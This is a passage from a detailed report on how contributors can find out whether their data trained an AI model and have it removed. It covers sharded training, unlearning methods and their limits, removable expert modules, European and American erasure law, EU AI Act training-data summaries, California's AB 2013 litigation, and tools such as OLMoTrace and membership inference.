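Replay saves little if the editor's records are scattered. A single record lies, on average, halfway through the run, so the trainer has to repeat half of it. With 20 records, the first is likely to come very early, so the trainer has to repeat about 95% of the run. When X removed a random 5% of the records, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

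Bourtoule and colleagues proposed sharded training, which splits the data among several models that share no information. A trainer with a million records might create 20 shards of 50,000, train one model on each, and combine the models' answers by vote. If a contributor withdraws a record, the trainer retrains only the model trained on that record's shard, which takes 5% of the computation needed to retrain all 20.

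The trainer can reduce retraining further by dividing each shard into slices. With four slices, it trains on the first slice, then on the first two, then on the first three and finally on all four, and saves the model after each stage. The stages process one, two, three and four slices, or ten in total. If the record is in the last slice, the trainer repeats only the last stage, which is 40% of the work. If it is in the first, the trainer repeats every stage. The average across the four slices is 75%, which reduces the computation for this removal from 5% to 3.75% of full retraining.

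The savings shrink quickly when one person has many records. The table shows the average share of training that the trainer has to repeat if the records are scattered at random, each occurs once and the shards have no slices:

| Records to remove | Replay from the best saved copy | 20 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 20 | 95% | 64% |
| 99 | 99% | 99% |

With random sharding, removing the data of the editor with 99 records therefore takes almost as much computation as retraining from scratch. The trainer could avoid this by putting all of a contributor's records in the same shard, which requires the kind of authorship data that OriginBlame keeps. Pages with many authors would still be a problem because each page can go in only one shard.

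Another option is to guess which records people will want to remove together. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, did this for small models. A typical request affected eight or nine of ten shards with random sharding, and half or fewer with their method. But they also added a step to recover lost accuracy, and unlearning time was within 7% of that for ordinary sharding.

Sharding can also make the model much worse, because each part learns from only a fraction of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards with 50 slices each:

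| Task | Removal requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| Reading house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| Recognising objects in ImageNet photographs | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the loss on complex tasks to about two points. But sharding then cannot remove data from that earlier training, which is where a language model uses most of its web data. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that sharding is rarely practical for modern language models because it needs special training software and far more storage.

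### Changing the weights directly

Most research on removing data from language models therefore tries to change the finished model. In ordinary training, software calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to make the training text more likely. Gradient ascent moves the weights in the opposite direction for the editor's records, so the model becomes less likely to produce them. The trainer usually combines this with ordinary training on some of the remaining data to limit the damage to the model's other abilities.

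The damage can still be severe, because the weights that store the editor's text also store everything else the model has learned. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) tested several methods on news articles. With gradient ascent, the models' knowledge of the articles they were supposed to keep fell almost to zero. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes smaller updates as the model becomes less likely to produce a text, did less damage but forgot less. One version still scored 54.4 out of 100 for word-for-word recall of the articles it was supposed to forget. The researchers were promoting their own method, so their comparisons may not show the older methods at their best.

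In the unlearning test on three Wikipedia contributors, Xue used NPO and compared their records with random sets of the same size. Unlearning a contributor's actual records did less harm to the rest of the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.0 to between 6.3 and 7.0 on the data the model was supposed to keep, compared with 7.4 or 7.5 for the random sets. But the contributors' records were harder to forget, and the model could still reconstruct at least half of the answers from them, compared with 5 to 45% for the random sets. This may be because other pages repeat the same facts, so even a perfect list of a contributor's records leaves out some of the text from which the model learned them.

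In practice, developers would also have to handle removal requests one after another. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) tested the unlearning method NPO on 20 successive requests, and the model collapsed after only a few. The paper instead proposes leaving the model unchanged and using a second system to correct its answers. Like the output filter that Apertus's developers promised, this removes nothing from the weights.

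### Whether removed content stays removed

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 models that other researchers had put through eight unlearning methods. The models had learned facts about invented authors, which they could not have learned from any other source, and the methods were supposed to remove some of those facts.

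Song and colleagues took questions that unlearned models no longer answered and searched the models' internal calculations for the missing names. In 85% of the models, the names were easier to find than in a clean model that had never learned about those authors. On a scale from 0 (the clean model) to 1 (the model before unlearning), the median score was 0.69, so the typical unlearned model had moved less than a third of the way to the clean model. The NPO method did best, with a median of 0, although 46% of its models still scored above the clean model.

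The remaining traces matter because later training can bring the facts back. Song and colleagues retrained some of the models on a few of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. In one group with shallow removal, 80% of the tested facts returned. In another group, which used the same basic method but removed the facts more deeply, 2.5% returned. Deep removal was possible in this test, but a user who sees only the model's answers may not be able to tell it from shallow removal.

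*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models tend to recover forgotten content even after fine-tuning on harmless data. This is a particular problem for models with public weights, since thousands of users may fine-tune them for their own purposes.

The internal test cannot certify that one person's data is gone either. In experiments by Song and colleagues, it predicted fairly well which models would recover facts, but its predictions of which facts would return were close to chance. It also stopped working as a measure of removal when they trained models to lower the score, which fell from 0.67 to 0.55 while the share of facts that returned rose from 28% to 39%. An auditor would therefore do better to use tests that the developer has not trained the model to pass.

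The test also requires a clean model for comparison. A real trainer would rarely have one, and if it did, it could simply use that model instead. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, found no existing method that reliably matches retraining without the data. For now, a trainer that has only changed the weights can honestly tell the editor that the model is less likely to repeat their text, but not that their contribution is gone.

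### Modules that a contributor can withdraw

A trainer can make removal much easier by keeping each contributor's influence separate from the start. FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, does this with a mixture of experts. Each layer of such a model has several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token.

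Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text. An organisation that wants to contribute takes a copy of this model and adds an expert, which starts out identical to the public one. It then trains only the new expert and a short list of numbers that the router uses to identify the kind of text the expert handles well. The public part stays frozen, so experts trained in different places are all trained to work with the same public model. The organisation shares the trained expert without sharing its data.

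The finished model combines the public expert with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. The research team already had all this data and used it to imitate private collections, so the project tested the technique and not whether real owners would agree to take part. Scores improved on all the tests in this selection:

| Test | Public model alone | With all the experts |
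|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Average of all test groups | 42.4 | 52.4 |

The average gain is about 24%, well below the 41% in the paper's summary. A smaller version of FlexOlmo with four experts averaged 47.8. A conventional mixture of experts trained on all the data together reached 51.5 with twice the compute, but only 46.3 with the same amount. Keeping the data separate therefore lowered performance, though by less than leaving it out.

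To withdraw data, a contributor asks the operator to delete the expert trained on it and the matching router entry. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed almost the same at unrelated tasks. Only that expert had trained on the news collection, so removing it deleted all the weights trained on that data. The operator does not have to retrain anything or estimate how much influence the data still has.

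For the best-scoring version, Shi and colleagues combined the experts and then tuned the router on public documents that resembled each private collection. They used the private data to choose these documents, so a faint influence could remain in the router after a contributor's expert is deleted. To remove that influence, an operator could repeat the tuning without that contributor's collection, or skip the tuning and accept an average score of 51.3.

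Deleting an expert also does not remove copies of the same text from other collections. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to take news out of the public data, but the public model would still have been trained on any article the classifier missed. People who have already downloaded FlexOlmo still have the expert. An expert can also leak a little of its training data while it is in use. Given the opening words of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which had not trained on that collection.

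The experts are too large to make removing one person's data practical. A Reddit user who wanted their posts removed would have to persuade the operator to remove everyone's posts or retrain the Reddit expert without that user's. Retraining one expert takes 50 billion tokens, which is a small fraction of the total but far too many to repeat for each user. The design would suit an organisation that acts for a group, such as a news publisher. If Serpentine's choirs had each trained an expert, one choir could leave without the other 14 losing their work, though a single choir's few recordings might not be enough to train a useful expert.

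Trainers cannot get the same benefit by cutting experts out of an ordinary model. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested a model with 128 experts per layer by switching off groups that seemed to specialise in a subject or language. Only one group was a genuine module. The others were entangled because the model's developers had trained all the experts together.

### Does the duty to erase reach the model?

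European data protection law gives people a right to erasure, but the law was written for records an organisation can look up. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed AI models in Opinion 28/2024 at the Irish regulator's request.

Under the EDPB's opinion, regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous or contains personal data, according to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024). If a developer used personal data unlawfully but can show that the model is anonymous, the violation should not make it unlawful to use the model, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains. A person's right to erasure would cover the training records of an anonymous model but not its weights.

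If the model still contains personal data, the consequences can be serious. When a developer has used data unlawfully, people can request erasure and a regulator can order it on its own initiative, according to *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, an academic commentary. *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, by the law firm CMS, mentions orders to erase part or all of the dataset or to retrain the model. William Fry, another law firm, adds that in severe cases a regulator could order the destruction of the whole model. These powers are discretionary, so a contributor cannot tell from either firm's account what will happen after a complaint.

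Research on unlearning makes it harder to rely on anonymity. A developer might show that its model no longer answers questions about a person, but Song and colleagues' results suggest that the information could remain in the model and return after more training. A careful regulator would therefore want evidence from the model's internals as well as its answers.

These orders also apply only if the data was used unlawfully. Someone who freely agreed to training and later withdraws consent is in a weaker position, because the earlier training remains lawful. They can still ask the developer to erase data it holds about them, but whether that includes the model's weights again depends on whether the model contains their personal data.

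In a few cases, American regulators have required companies to delete models developed with people's data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping the photos of users who had closed their accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

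The orders show that a regulator can treat a model as the product of improperly obtained data and require the company to delete it. This avoids the technical problem of removing individual records. But both cases ended in settlements with the FTC, and individual users had no right to demand the same result. A regulator would probably also be more reluctant to order the deletion of a general language model that millions of people use, especially if only a small part of its data was improperly obtained.

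A private settlement can require a company to delete a dataset without requiring it to change models trained on that data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and to destroy the downloaded files. The settlement did not require it to delete or retrain a model, so any influence the books had on a model could remain. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, so the remaining dispute was mainly about how Anthropic had obtained and kept the copies.

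Copyright owners would have a stronger claim against the model itself if its weights contained copies of their work. Two European courts reached different conclusions on this in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. In a case brought by GEMA, a music rights society, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of the lyrics to nine German songs, which the models could reproduce in response to simple prompts.

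The courts applied different laws to different evidence, so each could be right about the model it considered. A model may retain a famous lyric almost word for word but only general patterns from a photograph that appeared once in its training data. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a developer could reduce its legal risk by preventing word-for-word recall, for example with the Goldfish objective that Apertus's developers used. This would help the Wikipedia editor little, because the model could still have learned from their articles, and they would have a weaker legal argument for making the developer remove those articles.

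## Public training-data summaries under the EU AI Act

Before contributors can ask a developer to remove their work, they have to know that the developer used it. The EU's 2024 AI Act is meant to help them find out. Article 53(1)(d) requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot, on the EU market to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", even if the model is open source.

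According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, and it should respect trade secrets. A summary can meet this standard without helping someone who wants to know whether a particular website was used.

### What developers have to disclose

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) appeared on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish summaries began. It covers all data used at every stage of training, whether or not anyone holds rights in it. Developers can leave out pages that a chatbot only looks up while answering a question.

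| Part of the form | What the developer must publish | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Contact details, model names, languages, latest collection date and a size range for each type of data | The exact size and mix |
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it | The names of smaller ones, if it describes them in general |
| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders, and for which types of data | The rightsholders and their works |
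| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones that are publicly known | The names of the rest, if it describes them in general |
| Its own web crawling | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used chats or data from its other services, and which services | How much it used |
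| Synthetic data | Which AI models on the market generated it, and a description of any others | The generated text or images |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books | Titles |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Details of its filters |

The size ranges are wide. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers can tick the same box even if one used ten thousand times as much text as the other. Open Future, a policy group that had proposed its own version of the form, criticises the Commission in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* for accepting ranges instead of precise figures.

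A public dataset counts as large, and must be named, if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed. A collection of 200,000 books with 130,000 tokens each has only 26 billion tokens, so the developer could describe it in general terms, and a novelist could not tell from the description which collection it was.

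The Commission reasons that rightsholders who license their data already know what they signed. A stock agency that licenses its archive does, but the photographers whose pictures are in the archive may not know about the deal.

The list of crawled domains is the part most likely to help a website owner. Companies must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by size of content. A company that scraped 5 million domains would list 500,000, and the owners of the other 4.5 million could not tell from the list whether their sites were scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission does not define size of content, so a photo site could be listed if the developer counts bytes but not if it counts tokens.

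The list also leaves out pages that someone other than the developer collected. The Commission treats Common Crawl's snapshots as public datasets, so a developer that gets all its web text from Common Crawl does not have to list any domains. If developers named the snapshots, this would do little harm to most site owners, because they could look up their sites in Common Crawl's index. Publishers that asked Common Crawl to remove their articles would find it hardest to check, because the index hides them.

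If a domain is not on the list, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell its owner on request whether they used content from the site.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to retrieve. A developer that trains a model further on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

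### How good the published summaries are

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a training-data summary in March 2026, seven months after the duty to do so began.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, assessed the five public summaries they could find by January. Four were labelled as summaries under the Act. The fifth, a file about Microsoft's Phi-4 model, was not, but its layout resembled the Commission's form.

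The researchers wrote 242 metrics, or questions about a summary, such as whether it gives the provider's contact details. They scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave more weight to important questions. The transparency score reflects how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is. The usefulness score reflects whether people can find the document, understand it and use it to exercise their rights. These are the published results, with a recalculation in the last column:

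| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness | Average of the usefulness scores for each section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% | 97.1% | 94.5% |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% | 94.7% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM3 | 82.5% | 86.0% | 69.8% |
| Bielik v3 | 88.0% | 71.1% | 83.5% |
| Phi-4 | 33.3% | 24.5% | 30.3% |

Blankvoort and colleagues write that the overall score is the average of the section scores, but the last two columns don't match. They may have applied the weights differently than they describe. Apertus ranks first and Phi-4 last under either calculation, but SmolLM3, a small language model from Hugging Face, and Bielik, a Polish model, would swap places. The grades can therefore separate careful summaries from poor ones, but small differences between them mean little.

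A low grade also does not prove that a developer broke the law, because the researchers counted optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who volunteer more. A high grade can result from having few difficult fields to fill in, as with Bria AI, which trains its image generator only on licensed data, about which the Commission asks very little.

Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which continues to grade summaries. It had found 39 by early August 2026, and AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80, of which it has graded 64. These are the grades for some of the main developers:

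| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | A+ and B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C+ and C | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, with one C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |

Open European projects rank highest, though Bria AI has equally high grades for usefulness. Of the 64 graded summaries, 27 got D+ or lower for usefulness.

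The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none, a count it calls preliminary. Fourteen are Google's, six are Anthropic's and four are OpenAI's. Google publishes one document for a whole family of models, so some of its 14 may have a summary that does not name them.

Some of the missing summaries may exist somewhere the lab hasn't looked, since developers publish them in very different places. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) propose in *Recommendations* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, host all summaries on one central site. This would cost little and would also show at once which models have no summary.

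### What a website owner can find out

The differences between summaries matter most to someone with a specific question, such as the owner of a British recipe site who wants to know whether a model trained on its pages. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a B+ for both transparency and usefulness, so it is good but not among the very best. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes how frontier developers, those with the most advanced models, filled in the same fields:

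| Field | SmolLM3 | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | One named model | Anthropic has separate summaries for related models, while Google has one for a whole family |
| Public datasets | Eight large ones with links, plus a link to the full list for pre-training | Most name Common Crawl but not which crawls |
| Crawled domains | None, because Hugging Face did not use a crawler | None listed |
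| Crawler names | Not applicable | Missing from some summaries, including Mistral's |
| Collection dates | From April 2024 for the oldest dataset to February 2025 for the newest | Anthropic gives a date up to which it collected "some data" |
| Opt-outs | Left to Common Crawl and the maintainers of each dataset | Little on how they keep up with requests |

The recipe site's owner can get a fairly good answer about SmolLM3. Hugging Face names FineWeb-Edu and DCLM among the datasets, and anyone can download both. FineWeb's records include web addresses, so the owner could write a short program, or have someone write one, to search for the site's domain. A match would show that the page was in the dataset, but it would not quite prove that the model trained on it, because Hugging Face does not state in the summary how much of each dataset it used.

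The owner would also know whom to contact. Hugging Face gives an email address for legal matters and maintains FineWeb-Edu, but other organisations maintain DCLM and several of the other datasets, so the owner might have to write to all of them. A successful request would remove the pages from future versions of the datasets but would not change SmolLM3. The Commission's form has no field for how to request removal or what happens to a finished model.

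On opt-outs, Hugging Face writes that its web data comes from Common Crawl, which follows robots.txt, but this does not help sites that opted out after the crawler had visited. The developers of Apertus filtered out pages collected from such sites before they opted out, but Hugging Face does not mention doing so for SmolLM3.

Hugging Face also writes in its summary that it used the latest public version of every dataset so that SmolLM3 would reflect any opt-outs. But it gives 3 April 2024 as the date of The Stack v2's last update, six days before the opt-out cut-off for version 2.1.0. The date may be a mistake, but a programmer who opted out shortly before the cut-off still can't tell from the summary whether Hugging Face respected the request.

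The same owner would learn much less from a frontier developer's summary. It might confirm that the developer used Common Crawl. The owner could then look for the site in Common Crawl's index, but would not know which crawls the developer used or whether the developer's filters dropped the pages. If the developer also ran its own crawler and disclosed the crawler's name, the owner could search the site's server logs for it. The only other option would be to write to the contact address and hope for a voluntary answer.

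Even a large site may find nothing about its own data in a developer's summary. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped Reddit users' comments to train Claude, but the lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary.

Missing information about training data can also weaken a lawsuit. In a Hungarian case between the publisher Like Company and Google, a court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a model on press articles infringes publishers' rights. In the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised on 3 November that the questions about training were hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. A list of the domains used for training is the kind of evidence a publisher needs to answer that objection,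 though it would not have been enough for Like Company, because Szpunar also concluded that training falls outside the right at issue.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrections (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

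The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office has since also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond.

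Developers have some reasonable arguments for short summaries. The Act asks for an overview, and the Commission confirms that developers don't have to list individual works. Anyone who criticises a summary for not naming a particular article is asking for more than the law requires. But the Commission explicitly asks for crawler names and the top 10% of domains, so this argument does not excuse leaving those fields out. It is less clear whether writing "Common Crawl" is enough. Developers must name each large public dataset, and a company could argue that "Common Crawl" is a name, although the Commission's instructions refer to "snapshots".

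Publishing a list of domains might also create a security risk, because someone who wanted to plant misleading text in a future model's training data would know which sites to target. The risk is probably small, since an attacker could guess most of the largest sites anyway.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason for caution, and the Commission took them into account when it wrote the form. It left out the exact mix of data, the names of licensing partners and the details of filtering because rivals could use them. A developer that withholds a mandatory field to protect trade secrets is asking the Commission to reconsider a trade-off it has already made.

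### California's law and the trade-secret argument

xAI is testing the trade-secret argument in court against California's AB 2013, which has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the law covers, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or works protected by intellectual property rights.

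California's AB 2013 is broader than the EU rules in one respect, because it already applies to systems released since January 2022. But it sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law. It also does not require a list of domains. OpenAI's disclosure under AB 2013 groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partner data, user information and synthetic data, so the owner of the recipe site would learn almost nothing from it.

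xAI sued in December 2025. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It says the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training-data disclosure law on 4 March 2026. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but this was not enough for a preliminary injunction. He also criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November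 but had not published a decision by 28 November.

The two sides disagree about how much detail the law requires. California calls the summaries high-level and says xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI replies that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. But the summary xAI has published names only broad groups of data, which seems unlikely to help a competitor. xAI's argument is stronger if the state can later demand more. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

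Other developers' behaviour also weakens xAI's case. Hattingh, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published their California summaries. Both presumably have secrets to protect too, though a company may publish a vague summary because it is cheaper than a lawsuit.

The strength of the trade-secret argument depends on the kind of information. The proportions in a training mix and the filters behind it take many experiments to work out, so a rival would save time and money by seeing them. The names of widely used websites are worth much less, because every AI developer already knows them. The argument is harder to judge for a source that nobody else has thought of. A complete list of domains would reveal it to everyone, including people with no connection to the site.

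A lookup service could protect such sources and still help website owners. An owner would prove control of a domain, for instance by placing a file on the site, and the developer would say whether it had trained on pages from there. Rivals could not look up domains they don't control. BigCode already runs a similar check to confirm that an opt-out request comes from the right GitHub account. When the Commission revises the form, it could turn its voluntary recommendation into a requirement to offer such a service. Owners of small sites would benefit most, because their sites will rarely be in the top 10%.

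### A developer's own statement

Developers write their own summaries, and nothing in a summary proves that it matches the data used to train the model. If a company trained on a pirated book collection and left it off the form, its summary could still look complete and get an A from the AI Accountability Lab, because the lab's evaluators see only the document, not the training data. Correctness is one of their criteria, but they can only check whether the information is plausible and consistent.

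Outsiders can sometimes find a reason to doubt a summary, such as the date Hugging Face gives for The Stack v2. The lab also noticed in August that developers' summaries mentioned none of the data sources at issue in current AI lawsuits. The omission is suspicious but proves little, since the developers may dispute the claims or may not have been required to name those sources.

The AI Office can demand internal documents, and an employee who knows about an omission can report it through the whistleblower tool. But the Commission has said that the office will not check whether a developer used specific content. It will mainly check whether developers have filled in the form correctly, and a dishonest company could pass that check with false information.

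Shen and colleagues compare data transparency rules to nutrition labels. A food inspector can check a label by testing the food. To check a training-data summary in a similar way, an outsider needs much more than the summary, such as the training data and intermediate versions of the model. The developers of the open model Olmo publish both.

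## Olmo and testing whether a dataset matches a model

The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) show how much outsiders can verify when they have more than the model itself, which is all they have for most commercial models.

### What Ai2 publishes

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 released the models' training text and the pool of 9 trillion tokens from which it selected most of that text. It also released the training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

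Anyone can search this data for a website or rerun Ai2's filters. The obvious way to confirm that a model came from the data is to train it again. The original work on the model with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost roughly $2.75 million to rent. A university could afford to train smaller models. Ai2 released five of them on 30 November 2026, and the smallest takes about a day to pre-train on one machine with eight processors, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*.

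A second training run would still give slightly different weights because of rounding. Donaghy and colleagues criticize Olmo and other open models for this problem, which their own OPEN-1B avoids. An outsider therefore can't tell whether rounding alone caused the difference or whether Ai2 also trained on documents it did not publish. Nothing suggests that Ai2 did, but publishing a dataset does not rule it out.

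### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data" in *Olmo 3*, its announcement of the models. Its main tool for this is OLMoTrace, which highlights passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) applied the tool to the full training data of an earlier Olmo model, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

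Reading through all this text for every answer would take too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the text "the cat sat", the sorted entries would be "cat sat", "sat" and "the cat sat". All the places where a phrase occurs are next to each other in this list, so the software can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search. With 4.6 trillion entries, this takes only about 42 halvings.

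For each position in a model's answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the training data. It ignores passages that run past the end of a sentence, start or end partway through a word, or lie inside a longer match.

Most of the remaining matches are ordinary phrases, so OLMoTrace keeps only the least likely ones. It estimates how likely a passage is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data:

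P(passage) = p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(xₙ)

Suppose one passage has six common tokens that each make up 1% of the data, and another has three rare tokens that each make up one in a million. Multiplying the token frequencies gives scores of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁸, so OLMoTrace ranks the shorter but more unusual passage higher. The number of passages it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. Liu and colleagues had tried keeping the longest passages instead, but the documents this method found were less relevant.

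The software then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how closely they match the topic of the conversation. In a test on 98 answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the passages and documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

### Why a match does not show the cause

When Olmo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model could equally have learned the phrase from other pages or put it together from common words, so the story might have been the same if Ai2 had left the fan fiction out. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of an answer or as evidence for it.

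To show that a document caused an answer, researchers would have to retrain the model without that document and see whether the answer changed. Liu and colleagues say methods that estimate this effect from gradients need too much computation for trillions of tokens. At a much smaller scale, *TRAK* (2023) fine-tuned a language model on a set of abstracts, picked out facts that the model got right only after this training, and tried to identify the abstracts responsible.

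OLMoTrace can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks the match into short fragments that many files share. For snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. A programmer whose code Olmo has reproduced with new names might therefore not find it using OLMoTrace.

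OLMoTrace matches words, so "full traceability" is too strong a description of it. It is still useful to contributors because it usually gives the web address of the original page, which lets a site owner see at once that the page was in the data. It could also expose a gap in the data. If Olmo recited a long, unusual passage that was not in the user's question and OLMoTrace found no match, Ai2 would need to explain where the passage came from.

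### Membership inference with only the model

When the data is private, outsiders have to rely on membership inference, which usually starts from the loss, or how badly the model predicts a text. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a simple score for this:

M(d) = L̄ − L(d)

The score for a text d is L̄ − L(d), where L(d) is the model's loss on d and L̄ is its average loss on texts it has not trained on. If a model has a loss of 2.6 on one recipe and averages 3.0 on recipes it has not trained on, the recipe's score is 0.4. A high score suggests that the recipe was in the training data, but the recipe may just be easy to predict because it uses stock phrases.

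Even a small rate of false alarms can make the result for a single text almost worthless. Suppose a test flags 6% of the recipes a model trained on and 1% of the recipes it did not. If the developer trained on 10,000 of the million recipes on the web, the test would flag 600 of those and 9,900 of the others, so there would be only about a 6% chance that the model trained on any given flagged recipe. If the developer used half of all the recipes, the test would flag 30,000 of those and 5,000 of the others, and the chance would be about 86%. The owner of a flagged recipe usually has no way to know which case is closer to the truth.

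Early experiments made these tests look better than they were. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) write in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that apparent successes on language models usually came from badly designed experiments that allowed shortcuts. For example, if the training texts are all from before 2023 and the comparison texts are all later, a test can do well by recognising newer names and events. It would then flag any article from before 2023, even one the model had not trained on.

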